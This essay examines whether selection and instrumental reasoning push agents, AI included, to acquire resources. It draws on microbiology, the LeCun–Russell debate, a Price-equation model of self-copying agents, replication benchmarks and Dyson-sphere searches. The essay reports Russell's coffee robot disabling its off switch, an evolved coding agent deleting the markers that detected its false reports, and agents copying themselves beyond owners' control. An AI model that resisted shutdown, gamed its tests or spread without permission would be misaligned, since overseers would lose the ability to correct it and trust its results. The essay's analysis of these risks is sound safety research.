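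Rate and yield conflict partly for thermodynamic reasons. Lipson (2015) explains in *The complex relationship between microbial growth rate and yield* that a reaction that stored all the free energy of its ingredients would have none left to drive it forwards, so its rate would be zero. A pulley with equal weights stays still for a similar reason. Another reason for the conflict is that cells have to build enzymes, the proteins that carry out their reactions, and some high-yield pathways need a great deal of enzyme to run at a useful speed.

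When cells share one pool of sugar, a cell that uses it economically mostly benefits its neighbours. *Competing metabolic strategies in a multilevel selection model* (Amado, Fernández and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier work in which the strain that made ATP faster always drove the economical one to extinction in a well-mixed environment. With spatial structure, the fast strain won when food was abundant and the economical strain won when it was scarce. Spatial structure helps the economical strain because a cell's neighbours are then often its relatives, and they get the food it leaves.

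Amado and colleagues built a model to separate the effect of groups from that of space. Cells divide once they have stored enough energy, and groups split once they contain enough cells. Each group gets an equal share of the food, but within a group the fast cells take more than the economical ones. The researchers introduced one economical cell into a population of fast ones and recorded how often its descendants took over. Economical cells could succeed under a wider range of conditions in groups than in a well-mixed population. An economical cell still loses food to fast neighbours, but a group with many economical cells grows and splits sooner.

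*Metabolic enzyme cost explains variable trade-offs between microbial growth rate and yield* (Wortel, Noor and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which Bachmann and colleagues gave bacteria separate food supplies by growing them in droplets of nutrient solution surrounded by oil. When the food ran out, the researchers mixed all the offspring together and put them into new droplets. A bacterium that grew slowly but produced more offspring from its droplet therefore contributed more to the next round. The strains evolved higher yields and slower growth, just as the economical machine did better with a tank of its own.

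The conflict between rate and yield isn't universal. Wortel and colleagues calculated the growth rate and yield of hundreds of ways *E. coli* could run its metabolism. With plenty of sugar and oxygen, the fastest way to grow had 84% of the highest possible yield, so the bacterium gave up little yield for speed. When oxygen was short, wasteful pathways let it grow two to three times as fast as economical ones. Selection for fast growth therefore leads to much more waste in some environments than in others.

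Taking food faster doesn't always bring faster growth. Spor, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *"Ant" and "Grasshopper" Life-History Strategies in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, grew twelve strains of yeast from bakeries, breweries and wineries at three concentrations of glucose. At each concentration, some strains were "grasshoppers", whose cells used glucose quickly and grew large but whose populations stayed small. The "ants" had small cells that used glucose slowly, and they reached large populations. How fast a strain's cells used glucose explained between 37% and 70% of the variation in maximum population, but had no detectable relationship with growth rate.

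Three brewery strains and one bakery strain were grasshoppers at 1% glucose and ants at 15%. Strains that used glucose faster produced more living matter in total at 15%, but not at the lower concentrations. Spor and colleagues measured the strains separately, so their results don't show which would have outcompeted the others in the same flask. They do show that the rate at which an organism consumes food isn't fixed, and that an organism that consumes food quickly may use it to build a larger body instead of producing more offspring.

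Near starvation, growth rate and yield tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a cell needs one unit of food an hour to stay alive and turns the rest into growth. It puts half its food into growth if it takes in two units an hour, and 90% if it takes in ten. Lipson suggests that this explains why slow-growing bacteria in nutrient-poor water are often inefficient, whereas in richer conditions the fast growers tend to waste more. Bacteria that are short of phosphorus but have carbon to spare may also burn the carbon to get more phosphorus, so what looks like waste helps them grow.

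### Organisms that leave energy unused

The thrifty organisms described so far still use nearly all the food available to them. Other organisms leave available energy unused for a time, or lose the means of capturing it.

Dormancy is the most common example of natural selection favouring organisms that use less energy. Many plants spend years as seeds, and some bacteria form tough spores when food runs out. Suppose a cell has a reserve of 100 units of energy. If it stays active and uses 10 a day, it starves after 10 days. If it shuts down and uses 0.1 a day, it can last 1,000 days. The dormant cell misses any food that turns up before it wakes, so dormancy helps when famines are long and there are reliable signs that they have ended. Dormancy also weakens the link between survival and energy flow, since the survivors of a long famine may be the cells that used almost no energy.

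Parasites often lose organs that their free-living ancestors needed for feeding. A tapeworm has no mouth or gut because it lives in food its host has already digested, which it absorbs through its skin. Selection removed these organs once they used more energy than they brought in. The tapeworm still takes energy from its host and puts much of it into eggs, but its loss of a gut shows that selection doesn't preserve a general ability to gather energy for its own sake, and that an organism with an easy and reliable source can become unable to use any other.

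Animals also leave territory undefended when defending it would use more energy than it saved. Van Valen classed the food in a defended territory as reserve energy, which the owner isn't using but keeps from its competitors. Suppose a bird can eat 80 units of nectar a day, driving rivals away uses 30, and rivals would otherwise take half of the nectar in its patch. If the patch produces 80 units, defending it saves 40, so it is worth doing. If the patch produces 40, defence saves only 20 and the bird does better by sharing. If it produces 1,000, the bird can eat all it wants even after rivals have taken half, so it gains nothing by defending the patch. Selection here leads to the same result as the stopping rule for a deliberate agent, without the bird calculating anything.

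### Which conditions favour which strategy

In the *R*\* example, the loss rate decides whether the fast or the slow grower wins in the long run. The slow species grows faster at concentrations below 1, and the fast species above 1. If the loss rate rises from 0.1 to 0.4, passing the switching point of one third, the fast grower's *R*\* becomes 1.33 and the slow grower's becomes 2, so the fast grower now wins. Storms, predators or harvests that keep killing organisms leave more food for the survivors, which favours those that can use it quickly.

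Together with the experiments, this suggests the following pattern:

| Conditions | What selection tends to favour | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An unused supply within reach | Capturing more energy, quickly | Nobody else has to lose it first |
| A shared supply with frequent deaths | Fast growth, even if it is wasteful | Food stays plentiful for the survivors |
| A shared supply that stays scarce | Surviving on the lowest concentration | Competitors starve first |
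| Separate supplies for separate families | High yield | Relatives inherit what an organism saves |
| Long famines | Dormancy | Upkeep would exhaust the reserves |
| Energy that takes more to get or guard than it returns | Leaving it alone | The attempt would reduce expansive energy |

Lotka's principle is most reliable in the first row and needs more qualification in each row below, so the evolutionary argument has some force, but limited force. Selection often produces organisms that take more energy, because an unused supply of energy seldom stays unused once an organism can exploit it. But selection doesn't produce a drive to take more under all conditions, and it can favour organisms that take less.

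However, individuals that use energy sparingly rarely leave much for other species. Most of those described here use the energy they save to produce more offspring, which then use up the supply. A population would leave food uneaten only if its members limited their own numbers, and Van Valen notes that this is bad for the individuals that hold back even where it is good for the group. Selection can favour such restraint when groups that overuse their food die out and more careful groups replace them, but only if this happens fast enough to outweigh the advantage that unrestrained individuals have within each group.

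## Whether such drives need evolution, and whether selection acts on AI

Natural selection gave animals their appetites for food, territory and rank. Some critics of the pursuit claim conclude that a designed machine would lack such appetites unless somebody built them in. Other writers fear that selection will act on machines too and make them seek resources, whatever their designers intended.

### The evolved-drives objection

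The psychologist Steven Pinker made the objection in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, in a passage adapted for Popular Science as *We're told to fear robots*. He describes intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal comes from somewhere else. In his view, human reasoning comes with goals such as "dominating rivals and amassing resources" because it is a product of natural selection, which is competitive. He argues that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

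In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI systems have no survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but don't make it want to. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight over mates. Zador and LeCun concluded that the pursuit of dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

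Much of this agrees with Bostrom, whose orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. But instrumental goals don't depend on appetites. No human ancestor craved uranium, yet governments work hard to get it because it helps them produce electricity and weapons. The objection rules out evolved appetites as a source of acquisitive behaviour, but an agent could still plan to acquire resources because they help it achieve its goals.

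### Russell's coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces a Facebook discussion of the article. In that discussion, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied by imagining a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

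Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off on the way. The robot's expected value is 0.99 if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it, since pressing it removes that risk. The best plan therefore includes pressing the button, and the robot doesn't need to hate anyone or love power to reach this result. A spare battery that made delivery slightly more likely would be worth having for the same reason.

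Zador answered that attacking people is dangerous because they retaliate. In this example, a risk of more than 1% that retaliation would stop the delivery would make the robot leave the button alone. LeCun answered that designers would have to be very stupid to omit safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes. A penalty of more than 0.01 for harming someone would also change the robot's choice. Neither of them disputed Russell's calculation. Zador changed the robot's surroundings and LeCun changed its goal, so they disagree with Russell about how often real machines will resemble the example.

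The safeguards are harder to write than the comparison with brakes suggests. Zador remarked that an all-powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. Russell replied that designers also want to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. A penalty for harming people wouldn't prevent this, since the force field hurts no one, so designers would have to think of another penalty for blocking the off switch.

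LeCun proposed making objectives easy to correct. He pointed out that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, once the side effects became clear. Russell thought this showed the opposite, because a company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. Both lessons seem right. Facebook's engineers could correct the mistake because the software did nothing to stop them, whereas the coffee robot has a reason to prevent any correction that would make it deliver less coffee.

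Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of misaligned goals, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. Alex Turner thought the participants should have debated how likely power-seeking is to be the best policy, or to result from training. The theorems about random goals address the first probability, but LeCun's confidence was mostly about the second.

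### Whether instrumental goals are weaker

LeCun also held that instrumental goals drive behaviour much less strongly than built-in goals do. As evidence, he cited orangutans, which are intelligent but not very social and show little interest in domination.

For an expected-utility maximiser, an instrumental goal is as strong as its contribution to the final goal. The chess robot would give up as much for a faster processor as the extra wins were worth. But an instrumental goal lasts only while it serves the final goal, and LeCun was right that the coffee robot has no reason to resist being switched off once it has delivered the coffee. Another participant, Elliot Olds, gave the example of a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, whose task is never finished. An orangutan is more like the coffee robot. It can eat only so much fruit, and ruling other orangutans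 would bring it little more, so we can explain its restraint without assuming that instrumental goals are weak.

LeCun's better argument, in 2019, was that almost no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance to meet an objective, and it then carried out its task without referring to the objective again. Many systems now plan and carry out long tasks with software tools, so his argument no longer justifies dismissing the coffee robot. It still gives a reason to doubt, as Turner does, that a system's goal is the same as its training objective.

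Pinker questions whether agents would have the ability to acquire resources. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he describes intelligence as a collection of gadgets, each with knowledge of how to pursue particular goals. On this view, skill at chess wouldn't bring skill at acquiring power stations. Alexander (2026) replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that the systems best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in each. If planning ability generalises in the same way, an agent wouldn't need a separate gadget for gathering resources.

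Pinker also quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that designs a better processor and then finds that making it takes a factory, a lot of energy and materials from all over the world. This is a good reason to doubt that machines could improve themselves overnight. It also supports the usefulness claim, because the AI would need all of these resources.

Neither Pinker nor LeCun has changed his position much. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker still calls most stories of AI doom preposterous, beginning with the machine that turns our bodies into paperclips. His *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) also criticizes the forecast *AI 2027*. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, then kills the people in its way.

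LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blames recent incidents with rogue agents on leaky sandboxes, the enclosures in which developers test software (Constantin, 2026, *'I think he's completely deluded'*). A leak explains how an agent got out, but not why it did. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that proper safety standards would make AI development safer than building jets, according to the Korean article *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026). The article also reports his view that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear.

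The contrast between evolved and designed minds has also become less sharp since 2018. Developers train a language model on an enormous amount of human text, much of it about people who want money, status and victory, instead of writing its motives line by line. Thorstad points to the moral understanding that models get from such text, but they could also pick up human acquisitiveness from it. Training can then strengthen whatever behaviour succeeds, even without reproduction. If an agent practises on tasks where extra computing time raises its score, training will tend to reinforce the habit of obtaining computing time.

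### What selection requires

Zador and LeCun's premise was that AI has not been through natural selection. That could change, because selection doesn't require living things. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin gave conditions that apply to any population:

- Variation: its members differ from each other.
- Inheritance: offspring tend to resemble their parents.
- Differential success: members with some traits leave more offspring than members with others.

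AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection fairly easily. Developers release many versions, and users give them different instructions and tools. A copied file inherits everything in the original, and a company can train a new model on an old one's output. Some systems spread to millions of computers while others disappear.

Cars also meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They vary, engineers base new models on old ones, and popular designs displace unpopular ones, but cars have not developed a drive to acquire resources. When the conditions are met, some traits will spread, but which ones spread depends on what makes one system leave more copies than another. For cars, that is only what buyers like. A software agent that can earn money and rent a computer might also affect the number of its copies by its own actions.

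### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 that measures how far selection changes a population. Give each member a number *z* for the trait of interest, and let *w* be how many successors it has in the next round, counting itself if it survives. The average of the trait then changes by:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

A bar and E both denote an average over the population. The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is the average of *w* × *z* minus the product of their separate averages. It is positive when members with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term accounts for differences between successors and their parents, and Δ*z* is the average difference.

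Suppose there are 100 software agents, each of which earns £100 a month after paying for its own computer. Ninety, the keepers, hand all of it to their owners. The other ten, the copiers, hand over £50 and spend £50 on copies of themselves at £100 each. Every agent keeps running, so a keeper has a *w* of 1 and a copier has an average *w* of 1.5. Let *z* be 1 for copiers and 0 for keepers.

The average of *z* is the copiers' share of the population, 0.1. The average of *w* is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.05, and the average of *w* × *z* is 0.15. The covariance is therefore 0.15 − 1.05 × 0.1 = 0.045. Copies are exact, so the second term is zero, and the copiers' share rises by 0.045/1.05, or about 4.3 percentage points in the first month. After a year at the same rates, copiers make up 94% of the agents. If the hardware can run only 100 agents and crowding affects both kinds equally, the keepers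 fall from 90 to about 6.

No agent in this example has to want to reproduce, since a programmer might have written the copying rule by mistake. Selection favours the habit of turning income into copies, not wealth itself. An agent that earned twice as much but saved it all would have no more successors than a keeper. Van Valen similarly measured an organism's success by the energy it had left for growth and reproduction. If computers became scarce, an agent able to run on a cheaper one might spread instead, like the slow-growing microbes that needed less food.

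Owners can counteract this selection through the second term. Suppose they find a third of the copiers, including the new ones, at the end of each month and reset them as keepers. The term is then 0.1 × 1.5 × (−1/3)/1.05, or about −4.8 percentage points. This slightly outweighs selection, so the copiers' share falls from 10% to 9.5%. Owners can therefore keep the share down without finding every copier, as long as they continue the resets.

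### Bostrom and Hendrycks on where competition leads

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom considered what unrestricted competition would do to minds that can copy themselves. Biological evolution takes many generations to change people much, but a mind running on a computer could copy itself as quickly as it could pay for the hardware. Bostrom distinguished agents that spend some resources on things we value, such as friendship, art and play, from agents that put everything into multiplying. If the things we value don't help in competition, the second kind grows faster and eventually owns nearly everything.

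Bostrom describes two ways this could end: minds could still have experiences but spend all their time on repetitive work, or they could hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules until nobody is left to experience anything. He considers whether our love of display might survive because it advertises an individual's quality, as a peacock's tail does, but warns that future minds may find more efficient ways to prove their abilities. He argues that we can't rely on evolution to prevent these outcomes, though he doesn't claim they are inevitable.

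Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AI companies in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts with competition between firms and between armies. A firm that lets AI agents make decisions without waiting for human approval may work faster than its rivals, who then have to do the same or lose business. Agents that are hard to do without or to switch off last longer and have more influence on later designs. He therefore expects the most successful agents to be selfish, in the sense that they promote their own spread at others' expense, whether or not they mean to.

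Natural selection produced cooperation as well as selfishness, so Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would protect people. Animals help their relatives, but AI systems would be far more similar to each other than to us. People also help those who can return the favour, but a machine would have less reason to help us as we became less useful to it. Hendrycks suggests designing agents' motives with care, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

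The claim that competition makes agents selfish needs more support than the claim that it makes them use more resources. Customers also choose agents for being honest with them, and a firm whose agents cheat its clients may lose business to one whose agents don't. But customers mainly select for good treatment of customers, and an agent that bids up the price of electricity for everyone else may still please its client.

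### Machines that evolve or copy themselves

In 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues showed that parts of this process already work in the laboratory. Their *Darwin Gödel Machine* keeps an archive of coding agents. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, has that agent rewrite its own code, and tests the new version on programming problems. The underlying language model stays the same, so only the surrounding software evolves. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The system meets all of Lewontin's conditions, though the researchers decided what counted as success.

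Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems they tested could start a separate working copy of themselves without human help. Copying files is easy for a program that already has access to them, but a copy that has to keep running in the outside world must also get money and a computer.

*RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, covers more of the process. Its tasks include obtaining resources, copying a model out of the system that holds it, installing it on new hardware and keeping it running. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time on 15 of the 20 kinds of task when it had ten attempts at each. It could rent computers but had trouble passing identity checks and staying in operation for long. The researchers concluded that the models of early 2025 posed no credible threat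 of spreading by themselves. Today's models are much more capable, so this conclusion is out of date, but the list of obstacles is still useful.

The researchers set these tasks, so the results show whether agents can copy themselves, not whether they would do so unprompted. Selection among self-copying agents begins only if some make copies that nobody asked for, or if people ask for copies and then stop paying attention.

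### Breeders, exact copies and a single controller

At present, developers do most of the selecting, and they can select for obedience. Similar selection has worked quickly in animals. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding the tamest foxes on a fur farm. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups were eager for human contact, and by the twentieth 35% were. Developers have more control than Belyaev had, since they can inspect a model, retrain it or discard its whole line.

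However, AI agents can sometimes tamper with the tests used to select them, which Belyaev's foxes could not do. In one experiment with the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, researchers tried to evolve agents that wouldn't falsely report using a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false reports, although they had told it not to. Selecting agents that pass a safety test therefore favours both safe agents and agents that are merely good at passing, and developers cannot always tell them apart.

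Obedience also wouldn't keep resource use low. Livestock rarely resist their keepers, yet they and the crops that feed them take up most of the world's farmland because people find them useful and breed more of them. Obedient AI agents could take up land and electricity in the same way. But people would be the ones acquiring those resources, so the comparison supports a prediction about the AI industry's growth more than it supports the pursuit claim about agents.

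Another objection is that software can copy itself exactly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2007 that self-copying machines wouldn't evolve if their designers protected the instructions against errors. A standard 256-bit checksum, a short code calculated from a file, would miss only about one in 10⁷⁷ random errors. An agent that wants to keep its goals would also have a reason to use one.

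Exact copying limits selection but doesn't prevent it. The copiers in the example took over without mutation, because the population contained both kinds from the start. After that, selection had no differences left to act on. Without new variants, it cannot build up complicated abilities step by step, as it did in animals. But developers deliberately produce new variants, and the *Darwin Gödel Machine* produces them by rewriting its own code. Checksums don't prevent these intentional changes, because they are meant to catch accidental ones.

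Even if every agent obeys its owner, markets select among the owners. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that the firms that survive competition are those that make a profit, whatever their managers intended. Suppose two firms start with equal amounts of computing capacity and each earns 50% a year on it. One spends all its earnings on more capacity, while the other pays half to its shareholders. After ten years the first has 58 times its original capacity and the second has 9 times, so the first owns 86% of their combined capacity. Firms that let their agents earn money and spend it on growth therefore come to run most of the agents.

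Companies already behave this way, which gives Hendrycks's argument a firmer basis than the prospect of escaped programs does. Their growth is limited, though, because returns fall as an industry grows and shareholders eventually want their money. Governments can also tax or forbid kinds of growth that harm others, but a country that does so may worry about rivals that don't.

Bostrom concluded that the only remedy might be a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. This could be a democratic world government or a superintelligent machine. It could tax agents that only multiply and subsidise those that spend their resources on worthwhile lives. In a less sweeping version, companies that rent out computers would require permission for every copy, but this works only if nearly all of them take part. At the rate in the example, one copier that found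 a willing supplier could have almost a thousand descendants after 17 months.

A single controller could end the competition, but it would need enough computing capacity and force to stop anyone from restarting it. If the controller is a machine, it can remove selection pressure only by first acquiring more resources than all its possible rivals.

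## Expansion into space and the missing evidence for it

An agent that wanted as much energy as possible would have to leave its planet. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, and the Milky Way contains about 250 billion stars. If agents generally gather resources, an older civilisation or its machines should have spread through space and visibly changed part of the sky. Astronomers have searched for such changes and found none. This counts against the pursuit claim only to the extent that civilisations have existed whose expansion we could have seen.

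### What a large energy user would look like

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by how much energy they use. A Type I civilisation uses all the starlight that reaches its planet, a Type II civilisation uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses most of the starlight in its galaxy (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015, *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*). Humanity has not reached Type I.

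To catch all of a star's light, a civilisation could surround the star with a swarm of orbiting collectors. Astronomers call any such swarm a Dyson sphere, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, although it needn't be a solid shell. Dyson pointed out in 1960 that the captured energy has to come out again. A computer or a factory turns the energy it uses into heat, and if the heat didn't escape, the equipment would get hotter until it failed. In a steady state, therefore:

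α + ε = γ + ν

Here α is the starlight captured, ε is energy from other sources, γ is waste heat and ν is energy that leaves in other ways, such as radio beams. Each is a fraction of the available starlight. If ε and ν are small, a civilisation that captures 30% of its galaxy's starlight gives off about the same amount of energy as waste heat. Equipment at 300 K glows most strongly in the mid-infrared, at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, where a galaxy without much dust is faint.

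### How little it would take to spread

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated what it would take to send self-copying machines to every galaxy within reach. Their scenario starts with a square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which powers machines that mine the planet and launch the material into orbit. Other machines turn the material into new solar collectors, which power more mining. Growth is exponential, so Mercury is dismantled in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four, and the collectors form a swarm around the Sun.

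The swarm then powers the launch of the probes. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from local material, and a rocket to slow it down on arrival. The smallest acorns, which can do something similar, weigh about a gram. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors have an efficiency of one-third and the launchers an efficiency of one-half.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
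|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes, collecting the energy would take up to 11,400 years, which is very short compared with a galaxy's age. Armstrong and Sandberg think their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency are the most vulnerable. If space contained ten times as much coarse dust, probes would have trouble getting beyond the nearest galaxies.

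Running the same calculation backwards shows that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies.

Armstrong and Sandberg also argue that a civilisation could expand without all its members wanting to. One group might want to settle the universe, and another might want to escape its rulers, who might then send probes ahead to stop it. This makes expansion more likely, but we could learn little from it about what *most* agents want, since a few ambitious groups would be enough to cause it.

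### Hanson's frontier

The economist Robin Hanson argues that competition could eventually matter more than the settlers' original motives. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who settle at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources and launch *N* seeds towards other oases. If *A* seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, each colony founds *N*/*A* new ones. The frontier advances at speed *x*/*T*, where *x* is the distance between generations of colonies and *T* is the time between them. Hanson argues that selection will leave the leading edge made up of colonists with the highest *x*/*T* that still allows them to replace themselves, which requires *N*/*A* to be at least 1.

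For example, suppose that all colonists travel 10 light-years at a time at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. Patient colonists build for 180 years before launching, so they advance 10 light-years every 200 years. Hasty colonists launch after 30 years, so they advance 10 light-years every 50 years. After 10,000 years the hasty colonists are 2,000 light-years out and the patient ones 500, so the hasty ones get first choice of nearly every new star.

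Expansion into space meets the general conditions for selection only if colonies differ in their values, act independently and can't enforce claims to empty stars. Hanson (2008) accepts in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Armstrong and Sandberg say the probes they propose would fly straight to distant galaxies, leaving as few as two steps between the original culture and its furthest colonies. Selection would then have very few generations to act.

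Even where the argument holds, it predicts fast expansion more than thorough use of resources. Colonists who stopped to enclose a star would fall behind the frontier. Hanson expected few to remain far behind it, so a region the wave had passed through might look quiet and still hold vast unused resources. The model is therefore consistent with a lone inhabited planet like ours, though Hanson also expected a visible wall of colonisation in the distance.

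### Grabby aliens

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from a different puzzle, which is why humans appeared so early. If advanced life requires *n* very unlikely steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within a time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. With *n* = 6, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another has a million times the chance. Many small stars will last far more than ten times as long as the Sun, so if their planets are habitable, most advanced life should appear long after us.

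Their explanation is that expanding civilisations set a deadline, because later life cannot arise in space that they have already taken. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a speed common to all such civilisations, visibly changes the space it controls, prevents others from arising there and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. The model needs only three numbers:

- How often grabby civilisations appear, which the researchers estimate by treating today as a typical date for one to begin.
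- The power *n*, which they take from the timing of events in Earth's history and put between 3 and 12.
- The speed of expansion, which they infer from the fact that we see no such civilisations.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Quietness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and that we could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years. In its model, we don't see them because they travel almost as fast as their light. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, a civilisation that sets out from a billion light-years away at 90% of the speed of light arrives 111 million years after we could first see it. At 50%, we would have a billion years' warning. The paper uses the empty sky to estimate the speed, so the empty sky can't also be evidence that the model is right.

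If the model is right, civilisations are either very rare or hardly ever become grabby, which is awkward for anyone who expects both many civilisations and a strong tendency to expand. If grabby civilisations develop from quiet ones that last a million years on average, we can expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if fewer than about one in 10,000 of them become grabby.

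### Searches among galaxies

Griffith and colleagues examined about 100,000 galaxies in images from WISE, an infrared space telescope. None turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared light. Fifty gave off enough mid-infrared light to suggest they had converted more than 50%, but dust warmed by young stars glows in the same way, and the fifty include well-known dusty galaxies such as Arp 220. Among these galaxies, the survey therefore rules out civilisations that take nearly all of a galaxy's light, but the waste heat from one that took a third could have been mistaken for warm dust.

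In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) looked for much smaller amounts in 129 nearby galaxies. They modelled each galaxy's stars, dust and central black hole together, using its brightness in 24 wavelength bands. A swarm dims starlight as well as adding heat, so the two effects have to match. To test the method, they added artificial swarms of various sizes to the data. They could detect swarms that captured 4–5% of the light in old galaxies with little new star formation, but in dusty spirals a swarm had to capture about 20% to be detected. None of the real galaxies required a swarm to explain its light.

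Such a result limits the fraction of all galaxies that could contain a detectable civilisation. If that fraction is *f*, the chance of finding none among *N* galaxies is (1 − *f*)ᴺ, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3/*N*. For 129 galaxies, this gives an upper limit of 2.3% at 95% confidence. Curtis and colleagues put the limit at 2.6% for swarms that capture a quarter of the light, because their method would miss some of them.

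*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses the same rule with about 20,000 galaxies and reports limits of 1.7–2.9% of a typical galaxy's starlight. Curtis and colleagues object that the paper compares every galaxy with the Milky Way's brightness instead of the galaxy's own. The paper also leaves out galaxies with the colours of intense star formation or an active black hole, and a Type III civilisation might look like one of these. Curtis and colleagues also describe a 2016 search by Brian Lacki, which covered about three million galaxies but could find only those completely enclosed at temperatures barely above that of empty space.

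### Project Hephaistos

Searches within the Milky Way can detect a swarm around a single star. In 2024 Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, picked seven candidates from about five million stars within 1,000 light-years. All were small, dim stars called M dwarfs that seemed to give off more mid-infrared light than expected. Swarms capturing 7–17% of the starlight would have fitted the data. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, added three similar stars and found nothing unusual about any of the ten apart from the excess infrared light.

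The most likely explanation is that the extra light comes from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. WISE's images are blurred, so a star and a galaxy can appear as one spot. M dwarfs rarely emit detectable radio waves, but *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reports radio sources near candidates A, B and G. Sharper images showed that the source near G is an active black hole in a background galaxy. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) reports strong signs of contamination for B and C, weaker signs for A, E, F, H and J, and no clear signs for D and I.

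Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope settled two of these cases. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) found a galaxy about one arcsecond from D and another about as close to E. These galaxies account for the extra infrared light. The earlier data had shown no clear sign of a galaxy near D either, so the lack of one near candidate I is little reason to think its infrared light has a different source.

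Zackrisson and colleagues also explain why the project expected few such coincidences. The original team estimated that about 12 stars in a million would have a suitable galaxy close behind them. They applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths and got 2.4 cases. But a background galaxy can be the reason WISE detected a star at those wavelengths. Applying the same rate to all five million stars gives 60 cases. That figure is too high, because other checks would remove many of them, but a search through millions of stars can still produce seven false candidates.

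### Why the sky might be empty or quiet

The simplest explanation is that nobody is there. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that this is quite plausible given how little we know about the origin of life and intelligence. Suppose two cases are equally likely: either galaxies contain 100 civilisations each, or there is only one civilisation per million galaxies. The probability that the Milky Way is empty is then about one-half, even though the expected number of civilisations per galaxy is about 50.

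Jacob Haqq-Misra and Seth Baum proposed in 2009 that rapid expansion is unsustainable, so civilisations that attempt it collapse and the survivors grow slowly or not at all. Exponential growth has to end. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and at 2% growth a year it would need the Sun's whole output in about 1,500 years. About 1,300 years after that, it would need the output of the whole galaxy, but even light could have crossed only a small part of the galaxy by then. Slower expansion could continue, however. At 1% of the speed of light, settlers could cross the Milky Way in about ten million years.

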